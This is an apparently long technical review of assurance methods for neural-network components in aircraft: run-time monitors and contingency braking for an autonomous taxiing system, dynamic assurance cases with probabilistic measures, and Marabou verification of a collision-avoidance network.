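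(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

At least one monitor and at least one recovery function must work at every point of operation. Braking may be a good recovery function on any dry taxiway, but if the only monitor uses GPS, the aircraft is covered only on dry taxiways with good GPS reception.

ASTM also warns designers against using monitors to make up for a poor complex function. The 2017 edition treats repeated interventions in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function isn't working properly. The original TaxiNet left the runway in 9 percent of Berkeley's simulated runs, so it would be a weak candidate even with good monitors.

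The complex function in this architecture does not have to be software. In a piloted aircraft with a generic ground-collision avoidance system, one of ASTM's examples, the pilot is the unassured component. The US Air Force has fielded this type of system on F-16s.

### Four monitors and a contingency manager

Collins built its version on Boeing's taxiing platform. Three of its monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network. The fourth only checks whether the network's input resembles its training data.

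| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's velocity, as measured by GPS, over time | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or its error is larger |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration, starting from the best recent estimate | When both GPS and computer vision are missing |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft recover after a temporary slowdown or stop |

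A selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to a contingency manager, which also has a runway database and the aircraft's braking profiles. The contingency manager commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, depending on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest if it braked. The NORMAL command places no restrictions on the network.

The order of preference makes sense because the errors grow at different rates. If the GPS velocity is off by 5 centimeters per second to one side, the position estimate is off by 3 meters after a minute. An error of 0.01 meters per second squared in the measured acceleration puts the position off by ½ × 0.01 × t² meters after t seconds, which is half a meter after 10 seconds but 18 meters after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore bridge only a short gap. The GPS monitor stays accurate longer, but its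 position also drifts, so Collins resets it with the estimate from the computer-vision monitor.

If reflections off a hangar corrupt the GPS signal but the receiver still reports a small estimated error, a selector that chooses the most confident monitor will use the wrong position. Using the most pessimistic of the three estimates would be safer but would stop the aircraft more often.

### Why the aircraft slows before it stops

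Stopping is the simplest fallback, but an aircraft stopped on a runway blocks others. The requirements Cofer lists include keeping the aircraft on the pavement and avoiding unnecessary stops, and the SLOW command is the compromise between these two.

An aircraft taxiing at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If it holds its heading as it brakes, halving its speed cuts both the stopping distance and the sideways drift to a quarter. Suppose, for illustration, that it brakes at 2 meters per second squared while heading 5 degrees off the line. From 10 meters per second, it stops in 25 meters and drifts sideways by 25 × sin 5°, or 2.2 meters. From 5 meters per second, it stops in 6.25 meters and drifts 0.5 meters.

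Suppose that the center of the aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the taxiway's centerline, that the position estimate may be wrong by 1 meter, and that the brakes take half a second to act. With that delay, the aircraft drifts 2.6 meters at 10 meters per second and 0.8 meters at 5 meters per second. The contingency manager must therefore command a halt when the estimated error reaches 8 − 1 − 2.6 = 4.4 meters at the higher speed, but can wait until 6.2 meters at the lower one. Slowing down gives the network almost 2 meters more room to correct itself. It also gives the monitors time to reduce the uncertainty in their estimates, for instance if the centerline comes back into view.

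The calculation assumes the heading stays at 5 degrees. A network steering toward the edge would increase the angle during the half-second delay, so a real threshold has to allow for the fastest turn the aircraft can make.

### What Collins proved

Collins described the whole system in AADL, a modeling language for embedded hardware and software. The AGREE tool then checked *assume-guarantee contracts*, each of which states what a component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. Each contract covers one time step, and induction extends the result to the whole run, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains.

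For the taxiing aircraft, a contract might let the contingency manager assume that the true position lies within the reported error, and require it to command HALT whenever the predicted stopping point, plus that error, is beyond the edge of the pavement. A contract for the brakes would guarantee a stop within the distance in the braking profile. Together, these contracts imply that the aircraft stays on the pavement. The argument requires no guarantee from the network, so it holds whatever steering the network produces, within the physical limits on how fast the aircraft turns.

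Collins assured the selector and the contingency manager more rigorously, generating them from formal specifications by *synthesis*, in which software derives a program from a specification and produces a proof that the program satisfies it. Kestrel Institute, one of Collins's partners, develops synthesis tools. The Resolute tool linked an assurance case to the architecture model. The assurance case makes claims about the Simplex design, the diversity of the monitors, the correctness of the synthesized parts and the choice of contingency actions.

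These proofs establish that the system responds correctly to the position and error that the monitors report, but not that those reports are accurate. Cofer describes the monitors as using traditional algorithms that are "verified (or verifiable)", so a good deal of the verification may be unfinished. Someone still has to justify the error bound on each estimate, the braking profiles and the runway database.

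The computer-vision monitor has some of the same problems as the network. Engineers can trace an edge detector's code to its requirements, which they can't do for the network. But they still can't specify which grids of pixels contain a centerline, just as they couldn't specify which ones show a stopped car. Where the markings vanish at a runway intersection, an edge detector has as little information as the network does.

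The network-confidence monitor is statistical, and Collins gave it a role in which its mistakes do less harm. If it wrongly accepts a strange image, the aircraft may resume normal speed while the network steers badly, but the position monitors can still intervene. The aircraft waits longer than it needs to if the monitor rejects a harmless image.

### Tests in the simulator and on an aircraft

To test the monitors, Collins needed a network that would fail, so it trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., first without the monitors and then with them. It trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both monitored demonstrations, the system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. With the afternoon-trained network, it issued SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error. According to Cofer, the architecture maintained safety despite defects in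 the network.

The defect was well chosen, because Berkeley had found that afternoon shadows mislead TaxiNet. But the evidence is thin, because Cofer shows individual demonstrations and doesn't report how often the monitors acted in time or how many times they stopped the aircraft needlessly. All the defects were also in the network. A jammed GPS receiver, or low sun that blinds both the network and the edge detector, would have been a harder test of the unproven part of the argument.

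In 2019, at the end of Phase 1, teams working with Boeing tested their software on a small aircraft, after trials on a ground rig connected to X-Plane. DARPA describes an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, part of the Berkeley work, which detects anomalous inputs and chooses a safe response. In the live exercise, the assurance software detected an obstacle during taxiing, and a safety routine found and followed a route around it. When the team added noise to the camera feed or covered the view, the software detected this and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

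Stopping requires working brakes and enough room. Going around an obstacle requires determining where it is, how large it is and how much pavement remains beside it, so the recovery function also depends on perception. DARPA's account shows that the software ran on a real aircraft and handled the cases the team staged. It doesn't show how reliable the software is, because it gives no number of trials and no rate of missed detections or false alarms.

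### Learning a monitor from simulations

Collins's position monitors react to where the aircraft is heading. A monitor can also predict imminent failure from the surroundings, but nobody can write down in advance the conditions under which the network will fail. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learned them from data, using VerifAI and the same Scenic program of daytime conditions that had exposed TaxiNet's failures.

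The team ran 500 simulations and labeled each moment by what happened soon afterward. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 meters of the centerline within 10 seconds and stay there, a slightly looser requirement than Boeing's. A moment counted as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps later. The 5-step gap gives the backup time to act, and the 8-out-of-10 rule ignores brief lapses. The team used these labels to train a decision tree, a chain of simple questions such as whether it is past noon and whether the sky is clear.

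They left the camera image out of the monitor's inputs. A monitor should rely on data that remain trustworthy when the network fails, and an image that causes errors in the network may well cause errors in its monitor. The first version of the monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised alarms mostly between noon and 6 p.m. under clear skies, and raised far fewer in heavy cloud. The tree's alarms reflected the same shadow problem that Berkeley's researchers had found earlier by studying plots and images.

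With this monitor in place, the aircraft still often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centerline. The team added skid marks to the inputs and had the monitor use the last 10 time steps, to distinguish a long stretch of marks from a small patch that the aircraft would recover from on its own. The new monitor raised an alarm after 10 steps on skid marks and handed control to a backup, which steered the aircraft back to the center. Control returned to TaxiNet once the aircraft was past the marks.

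Torfah and colleagues considered *exact learning*, which looks for the simplest rule that fits every example, but the inputs have too many combinations and the simulator's output is noisy. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks gives 6,144 combinations at every time step. They used approximate learning instead. Its usual guarantee is that, with enough data, the monitor will very probably be right in most cases. The guarantee covers only cases drawn the same way as the training data, which here means cases generated by the Scenic program in X-Plane. Moments within one run also resemble each other, so the 500 runs are a smaller sample than the number of labeled moments suggests.

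The team trained the monitors to favor false alarms over missed detections, and the resulting monitors missed fewer of the cases in which the aircraft left the runway. They did not go as far as building a monitor that never misses, because it would raise so many alarms that people would ignore it. They acknowledge that learned monitors lack the hard guarantees of monitors written from a specification.

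Two simplifications in the experiment favor good results. The simulator supplies the location of skid marks, but on a real runway the marks change from week to week, and finding them would probably require a camera. The backup was a mock controller imitating a human, so the experiment did not test whether a real person would take over quickly enough.

### Whether a monitor can be simpler than the network

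Run-time assurance is useful only if the monitor and the backup are easier to verify than the component they guard. Cofer asks on one of his slides whether engineers can define such monitors and backups. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic.

Taxiing is close to the best case for a monitor, because the dangerous condition is a position, which instruments other than the camera can measure, and the safe response is to stop. A monitor can check that an aircraft is 4 meters from the centerline by comparing its measured position with a runway database, without recognizing the centerline in an image. A database can't help check a network that has to recognize unexpected obstacles. The monitor would have to detect obstacles too, so the objection that it must solve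 the same problem as the network holds unless another sensor, such as radar, makes detection easier.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. The backup can then be something nobody has proved safe, such as another neural network, because the system acts only on plans that pass the check. The paper proves the architecture safe and applies it to simulated groups of F-16s whose neural networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. But checking whether a plan leads to a collision requires knowing where the aircraft are. TaxiNet's errors are in its estimate of position, so this method would still need Collins's independent monitors.

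Later researchers have tried to get more information from the camera itself. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network that estimates an uncertainty for each runway feature it detects. Its monitor borrows a technique from GPS receivers, which compare redundant satellite signals and flag a measurement that doesn't fit the rest. This check would catch a single misplaced runway corner but might miss an error that shifts every feature consistently. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derives conditions on the network's outputs from the safety requirement, so that software can monitor them.

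According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the run-time layer is meant to limit the learned controller's authority to situations in which its assumptions hold. The layer has not made the network itself verifiable, and proponents no longer present that as its purpose.

### Why use a network when GPS works?

The contingency manager can locate the aircraft by GPS, but a conventional controller steering by GPS could not replace the network, partly because following the centerline takes much more accuracy than guarding an edge. On a runway 45 meters wide, the edge is 22.5 meters from the centerline, so a position that may be wrong by 3 meters is good enough to stop the aircraft in time, but not to keep it within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Collins's safety goal was to stay on the runway or taxiway. The architecture therefore does not guarantee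 Boeing's 1.5-meter requirement, and meeting it still depends on the network.

Cofer says the reason for having several different monitors is to increase *availability*, the share of the time in which the aircraft can do its work. An aircraft that halts whenever GPS drops out is safe but may be of little use. If GPS is usable 95 percent of the time and the centerline detector 80 percent, and their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once only 1 percent of the time. The inertial monitor can cover the shorter periods when both are out.

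This reply is a better argument for having several monitors than for having the network. The aircraft has to stop once all the position monitors have lost track of its position, however well the network is steering. The network can make taxiing more accurate, but it can't take the aircraft anywhere that conventional instruments can't track its position, unless engineers are willing to rely on the confidence monitor alone.

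Boeing's June 2021 patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* describes correcting the aircraft's GPS position with the cross-track error that a neural network estimates from camera images. That could make the GPS position more accurate, but the corrected position would no longer be an independent check on the network. Collins avoided this problem by resetting its GPS monitor from the conventional centerline detector, although a dirty lens could still cause errors in both the detector and the network if they share a camera.

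## An assurance case for taxiing that is re-evaluated in operation

Collins's monitors can slow or stop the taxiing aircraft, but what they detect doesn't change the assurance case that justified letting it taxi. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Erfan Asaadi, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center for the contractor SGT (later KBR), tried to connect monitoring to the assurance case. Their dynamic assurance case for Boeing's aircraft includes the probability that the aircraft is close enough to the centerline, computed while it taxis. DARPA had asked in 2017 for "a measure of assurance that can also evolve with the system".

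### The parts of the case

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Asaadi, Denney and colleagues (2020) proposed a general framework for such cases and a system architecture to support them. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) described the contents of these cases in detail, again using taxiing as the example.

In the structured argument for taxiing, the claim that the aircraft never runs off the side of the runway depends partly on the claim that it stays within a set distance of the centerline. The second claim depends partly on the accuracy of the network's position estimate.

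The *safety architecture* shows the barriers that keep a fault from leading to an accident. Engineers draw it as *bow tie diagrams*, with causes on the left, a hazard in the middle, consequences on the right and barriers in between. Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk in poor visibility. The hazard is straying too far from the centerline, and possible causes include a controller malfunction and hidden centerline markings. One of the four barriers against this hazard, perception failover, disengages the network when the aircraft deviates too far or for too long. If the aircraft strays anyway, emergency braking is the last barrier before it leaves the runway.

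Each barrier has an *integrity*, the probability that it works when needed. Suppose the markings are hidden in 5 percent of operations and perception failover has an integrity of 75 percent. Then the threat from hidden markings gets past that barrier in 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 percent, of operations. Multiplying like this across a row of barriers assumes that they fail independently, but fog could defeat several at once. The slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) list dependencies between barriers among the planned extensions.

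AdvoCATE, the NASA tool, stores the argument, the bow ties, and records of hazards, requirements and evidence in one linked model. It can also generate parts of an argument from reusable patterns, according to NASA's *AdvoCATE*. For use in operation, the team added *indicators*, which set a threshold for a measured quantity over a stated period, such as at most two failures of a barrier in ten taxi operations. AdvoCATE imports live data from simulations or sensors and shows in green or red whether each condition holds.

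Evidence can also have conditions, for example that a signal has arrived at each of the last three time steps. The software colors the evidence green, orange or red according to the monitored data, then uses those colors to determine the colors of the claims above. A claim is green only if everything directly below it is green. Under the strict rule, one red item makes the claim red. Under the permissive rule, the claim turns red only if nothing below it is green. The strict rule is right when a claim needs all of its support, because a working brake doesn't compensate for a missing position estimate.

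The colors and numbers can change during a mission, but the argument itself should change only between missions. Asaadi, Denney and Pai reason in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* that the argument's main purpose is to convince people, who need time to review it. Other researchers present ENTRUST, a method for self-adaptive software, in *Architecting Trustworthy Self-adaptive Systems* (2019). It instead produces a new version of the case with each reconfiguration.

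### The assurance measure

An *assurance property* is a statement about the system that engineers want to rely on, such as that the aircraft stays within 2 meters of the centerline. An *assurance measure* is a probability that expresses how much confidence the available information justifies in that property. For taxiing, it is

Pr(|CTEₐ| < 2 m),

where CTEₐ is the aircraft's actual cross-track error, which the software can't observe directly. The limit is slightly looser than the 1.5 meters in Berkeley's tests. Boeing derived its performance objectives from interviews with professional pilots.

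Unlike an ordinary monitor, the measure accounts for instrument error, and the difference is clearest near the limit. If an instrument puts the aircraft 1.8 meters from the centerline and the limit is 2 meters, an ordinary monitor reports no violation. But if the instrument's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, the probability that the aircraft is really within the limit is only about 66 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, it is about 98 percent. The measure can also combine several monitors and forecast the next few seconds.

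### Estimating the measure from images

The team first studied the network alone. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts the network's error on a new image from its errors on similar images. Each prediction has a standard deviation, which is larger when the new image is unlike the earlier ones.

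They took a network trained on clear noon images and ran it on 5,600 samples from clear and overcast noons. They fitted the Gaussian process to 600 of these and tested it on others from the same conditions. The network's actual error fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 68 percent of the time and within two standard deviations 91 percent of the time. A normal distribution gives 68 and 95 percent, so the actual error fell outside the wider band almost twice as often as it should have.

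The predicted uncertainty was noticeably larger in fog and at 6 p.m., which suggests a way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. It was also large for about the first 350 images of one clear noon run, and some of the actual errors there fell outside even the wider uncertainty band. The team suspected that it had collected too few samples in those conditions. The Gaussian process compares images by the features that the taxiing network extracts from them, so it can't tell two very different images apart if the network extracts nearly the same features from both.

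An accurate network doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays on line, and a Gaussian process is slow with images. For the complete system, the team therefore built a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which represents how uncertain quantities influence one another from one moment to the next. It divides the width of the runway into nine intervals, seven of them within 2 meters of the centerline, and gives each a probability of containing the aircraft. Two kinds of information update these probabilities:

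- The aircraft's previous position and the network's previous estimates of position and heading indicate where it has probably moved, since the controller steers by those estimates.
- The current camera image indicates where it is now. A set of 280 decision trees turns the image into a probability for each interval, and an outlier detector reduces the weight of strange images.

The assurance measure is the sum of the seven inner intervals. The software can also run the model forward without new observations, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. The team chose this horizon of about 2 seconds based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-meter limit.

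To build the model, the team used about 37,000 simulated images, each paired with the aircraft's true position and the taxiing network's estimates. The simulator supplies the true position automatically, but on a real runway someone would have to measure it. Although the team didn't have the images Boeing had used for training, the team's decision trees depend on the same camera feed as the network.

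### From a probability to a command

The team rejected the taxiing claim whenever the model gave the aircraft at least a 30 percent chance of being outside the limit:

Pr(|CTEₐ| ≥ 2 m) ≥ 0.3.

They and Boeing used engineering judgment to settle on 30 percent, weighing the danger of leaving the runway against the drawbacks of stopping too often. The aircraft's contingency system then combined the measure with a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to run off the side, and chose to continue, slow down or stop. Collins's design uses similar commands but bases them on a position and its error bound.

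The team designed the model to spread its probability evenly over the possible positions when its inputs are unlike the data used to build it. If each of the nine intervals then gets an equal share, the two outer ones together get 2/9, or 22 percent. That is below the threshold, so the claim would stand even though the model gave no information about where the aircraft was. At Boeing's suggestion, the team also computed the measure for a tighter limit of 1.43 meters. Four of the nine intervals lie outside that limit, so the same even spread would give 44 percent and the claim would be rejected.

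### How often the measure was right

The team tested the model on simulated runs at times of day and in weather not used to build it. For each image, they compared the model's result with the aircraft's true position. They did the same for a simpler check that flagged a deviation whenever the taxiing network's own estimate exceeded 2 meters. They used two versions of the taxiing network. In the table, "caught" is the share of images with a real deviation that the method flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of images without a deviation that it flagged.

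| Taxiing network's training images | Test conditions | Network's own estimate: caught | Network's own estimate: false alarms | Bayesian model: caught | Bayesian model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
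| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 0% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2% |

In the two lower rows, the taxiing network's own estimate missed most deviations, while the Bayesian model caught 80 and 99 percent of them. In the overcast test, however, the Bayesian model also raised a false alarm on one in five harmless images. At that rate, if the aircraft were outside the limit 5 percent of the time, about four in five flagged images would be false alarms. A contingency system that stopped the aircraft at every alarm would hardly let it taxi.

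The perfect scores deserve some caution, because *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* doesn't report how many deviations each test contained. If the model caught all of 100 independent deviations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Successive images in one run aren't independent, so 100 deviations drawn from them would be weaker evidence. The authors say they are "cautiously optimistic" about the model and describe its validation as "admittedly not exhaustive".

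These results measure how well the model recognized a deviation that was already happening, but not how often it gave a warning beforehand. The team didn't publish the two counts needed to measure that: how many crossings of the limit the 2-second forecast predicted, and how many predicted crossings never happened. The 2023 slides give only individual examples of forecasts, for shadows, obscured markings and a runway intersection without a centerline. TaxiNet had failed in much the same conditions in Berkeley's simulations.

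Boeing's aircraft displayed a version of the measure to the safety crew. DARPA credits the Phase 1 taxiing results jointly to Berkeley, Collins and SGT, so those tests don't show how much the measure contributed.

### Revising the risk between missions

Once the aircraft is in service, engineers can also use its record to revise the bow tie. Denney and Pai's main worry is *practical drift*, in which operators loosen safety measures a little at a time to improve performance, nothing goes wrong, and the risk rises unnoticed. (Vanderbilt's team in the program recomputed risk during a mission instead.)

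In their worked example, perception failover succeeds in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity is 24/32 = 0.75. To clear the runway faster, operators then allow the aircraft to deviate further before the network disengages. By the original standard, the barrier fails in four of the next ten operations. Bayes' rule here amounts to adding the new counts to the old:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714.

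Denney and Pai also raise the estimated chance of hidden markings from 5 to 6.7 percent. Together, the two changes increase the estimated probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 operations. The *risk ratio*, the new probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49, although the risk stays in the "low" category. If operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate reaches about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved probability. In both cases, the estimated risk exceeds the approved level, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

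The calculation can reveal drift before an accident happens, but ten operations are a very small sample. If a barrier still worked 75 percent of the time, there would be about a 22 percent chance of at least four failures in ten operations. A ratio of 1.49 could therefore be due to chance.

The example also counts the same ten operations in two ways. It assumes that the markings were hidden four times. The barrier is needed only when the markings are hidden, so it had four chances to work and failed every time. Its integrity would then be 24/36, or 0.67, rather than 0.714. Denney and Pai offer the numbers only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that their prototype calculates with averages and leaves out the uncertainty around them. Retraining the network would add another problem, since the old test counts describe a different network.

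### Can a number express confidence?

Any weakness in the model or its data also weakens the assurance measure. The team decided which quantities influence which, divided them into intervals and trained the model in a flight simulator. If the simulator renders fog inaccurately, a probability of 95 percent in simulation might correspond to 70 percent on a real runway, and no one could tell from the number alone.

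The Bayesian model is also a learned component that needs assurance. Asaadi, Denney and Pai accept this and suggest applying their method to the model, but that only moves the problem to another set of statistics. Their better reply is that the model, unlike a network with 100 layers, is simple enough for engineers to inspect and perhaps verify formally. This is convincing for the model's tables of motion probabilities but less so for its 280 decision trees, which take images as input and so, like the network, lack a specification.

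Critics of quantified assurance cases question more broadly whether one probability can express the strength of a whole argument. Suppose a safety claim needs ten supporting claims, each with a probability of 95 percent. The chance that all ten hold is about 60 percent if they are independent, and 95 percent if they always hold or fail together. The argument diagram doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and no calculation over it can include a hazard that everyone forgot.

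A single score also hides the reasoning that reviewers have to judge. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, the explicit argument is the main innovation of assurance cases compared with standards-based assurance. Some researchers prefer to search systematically for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false, and then either answer each one or change the system. Reviewers can dispute these answers much more easily than the difference between 92 and 95 percent.

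In 2011, Denney and Pai worked on measuring confidence from the structure of an argument. By 2020, however, they and Asaadi criticized such methods for relying on subjective data, which makes the results hard to validate objectively. The assurance measure covers only properties that engineers can check against recorded data, such as the aircraft's position, and the rest of the argument stays in words. In 2023, Denney and colleagues described the goal as "insight, not numbers".

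That answers much of the criticism, because the probability of being within 2 meters is a claim about an aircraft, and enough measured runs could show it to be wrong. The reply is harder to reconcile with the same slides' suggestion to replace the three colors with degrees of belief and pass those up the argument. That would again raise the problem of combining claims when nobody knows how they depend on each other.

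Rare accidents provide too little data to check an estimated probability, and Denney and Pai regard the risk ratio as a step toward getting around this problem. If a model understates the old and new risks by the same factor, the ratio is still correct. But the 30 percent rule and an approved limit of one runway departure per million operations both depend on the absolute risk, so the ratio can't support decisions based on them.

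Other researchers have adopted parts of the approach. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) also proposes continuing to estimate the key parameters of its reliability model during operation. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (2024), Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues connected a NASA assurance case to the software operators use to supervise a fleet of rovers.

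AdvoCATE already updated indicators from live data, although people still have to rewrite the argument when its reasoning fails. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) is therefore too harsh in claiming that AdvoCATE can't maintain an assurance case at all.

The wider problem was still open at the end of 2025. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), design-time and run-time evidence are often separate, which leaves assurance arguments fragmented and hard to maintain. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) trace the gaps in assurance to the causes of uncertainty in the arguments. They propose a combination of extensions to conventional methods, which they say "may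 go some way" toward closing those gaps.

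## A collision-avoidance network, from analysis to flight test

In Phase 2, Boeing's challenge problem changed from taxiing to avoiding collisions in flight. A neural network had to plan an uncrewed aircraft's path around another aircraft and back to its original route. TaxiNet's input was 216,000 pixel values, but the avoidance network takes only eight numbers describing positions, headings and speeds. Engineers can define a set of situations exactly, and software can then check the network's output in all of them at once.

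### Boeing's avoidance planner

Aircraft have to stay *well clear* of each other, most often by being assigned different altitudes. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) addresses a harder case, in which two aircraft have to separate horizontally in airspace where no controller or fixed procedure keeps them apart.

They trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simplified, flat simulation. The network's aircraft and the other aircraft, the *intruder*, started on a circle and flew toward its center, so most encounters were potential conflicts. Training took 100 million steps, or about three years of simulated flight. The simulated aircraft could turn at no more than 3 degrees per second. The Cessna Caravan that Boeing planned to use can turn at 5, so it should be able to fly a path that works in the simulation.

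Sending the network's commands straight to the aircraft's controls caused oscillations, so Boeing ran the network inside the simple simulation and recorded the path it produced as 19 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, followed by one from the original route. The plan covers 400 seconds and takes less than 60 milliseconds to compute. Other software can inspect the whole plan before the aircraft follows it, which is impossible with a network that issues one steering command at a time.

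In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the planner avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. In the failures, the aircraft had started too close to the intruder, so the rate depends heavily on how Boeing chose the starting positions. The simulation assumed that there was only one intruder, that it never reacted, and that the planner knew exactly where it was. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the planner needs a safety layer on top.

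### How Marabou answers a question about a network

Collins analyzed the network with Marabou, a verification program that researchers at its partner Stanford University helped develop. The user gives Marabou a network and a list of constraints on its inputs and outputs, usually describing behavior that should never happen. Marabou then searches for an input that satisfies every constraint, which would be a counterexample. If Marabou proves that none exists, the network never behaves that way under the stated conditions.

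The method depends on the network's *ReLU* units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once Marabou assumes which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard algorithms can decide whether a set of linear constraints has a solution.

A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that its input x is the distance in kilometers to an intruder on the right, between 0 and 4, and that its output y is a turn rate in degrees per second, with positive values to the right. The network computes

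y = −1 + 4 × ReLU(x − 2) − 8 × ReLU(x − 2.5).

Tests at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometers all give a left turn, away from the intruder. To find out whether the network ever turns right at half a degree per second or more, Marabou can split the problem into four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible distances | Output | Can y be 0.5 or more? | Can y be 1.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | x ≤ 2 | −1 | No | No |
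| Active | Inactive | 2 ≤ x ≤ 2.5 | 4x − 9 | Yes, from x = 2.375 | No, needs x ≥ 2.625 |
| Active | Active | x ≥ 2.5 | 11 − 4x | Yes, up to x = 2.625 | No, needs x ≤ 2.375 |
| Inactive | Active | None | – | No | No |

The network turns toward the intruder at distances around 2.5 kilometers, which the five tests did not reveal. The last column gives a proof that the network never turns right at 1.5 degrees per second or more, because assuming such a turn leads to a contradiction in all four cases.

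Each added unit can double the number of cases. The network Collins checked has 128 ReLU units, which gives up to 2^128 cases, or about 3 × 10^38. Marabou avoids most of them by first working out the range of values that each unit can take. If a question about the small network covers only distances from 3 to 4 kilometers, both units are always active, so Marabou doesn't need to split the question into cases. According to *Marabou Tutorial*, working out the ranges can also show early that a question has no solution.

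### What Marabou found in Boeing's network

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, analyzed a version of the network that controls only the aircraft's turn rate and has to keep it at least 2,000 meters from the intruder. They had to simplify the questions to fit Marabou's linear constraints. For example, two of the inputs depend on each other through the sine of the angle to the goal, so each analysis fixed that angle, and any proof applies only to the angle used.

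They wrote six encounters as constraints and asked whether the network could do something other than what they expected.

| Encounter | Unwanted behavior | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, 2,000 m apart | Flies straight | Found | 0.02 s |
| Intruder overtaking, within 2,500 m | Flies straight | Found | 4.0 s |
| Side by side in the same direction, within 2,500 m | Flies straight or turns toward the intruder | Proved impossible | 12.3 s |
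| Side by side in opposite directions, 2,000 m apart | Flies straight or turns toward the intruder | Found | 0.03 s |
| Intruder approaching from the right, 2,000 m away | Turns right | Found | 0.08 s |
| Intruder 10,000 m away | Turns hard left | Found | 18.7 s |

Five of the six checks found a violation, but they are not equally serious. Because the network's output changes continuously, a network that turns left for some head-on intruders and right for others has to fly straight for some in between, so the head-on violation may occur only along a thin boundary. Turning right to pass behind an aircraft crossing from the right is a normal way for a pilot to give way. A hard left turn when the intruder is 10 kilometers away is more difficult to excuse.

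The two results for aircraft flying in the same direction also conflict. As printed, their input constraints are identical, so if no input produces a turn rate of zero or more, none can produce exactly zero. At least one of the two rows probably contains a misprint.

Liu and colleagues next tested how easily small input errors reverse a turn. In five situations, they shifted all the inputs, which are scaled to ranges such as −1 to 1. With shifts of up to 0.01, no turn changed direction. At 0.02, which corresponds to 3.6 degrees for an angle, Marabou found a shift that changed a strong left turn into a right turn. An aircraft with slightly noisy sensors could alternate between left and right turns.

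The most important check concerned the 2,000-meter limit itself. Suppose the aircraft is exactly at the limit, with the intruder on its right and both flying at the same speed. Write ψ for the intruder's heading minus the aircraft's heading, and ω for the angle the aircraft turns in the next second, with right turns positive. The distance then shrinks whenever

ω > ψ.

If the intruder is directly to the right and pointing 2 degrees toward the aircraft's path, ψ is −2, and the aircraft has to turn left by at least 2 degrees. If it turns left by only 1 degree while flying at 60 meters per second, the gap between the two aircraft closes at about 1 meter per second.

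The aircraft can turn by at most 3 degrees in a second, so the network's choice matters only when ψ is between −3 and 3. Marabou found violations in this range for every intruder angle the team sampled. Liu and colleagues attribute the violations to the training, which rarely reached these conditions, and suggest using the counterexamples as extra training data or as starting points for new training runs.

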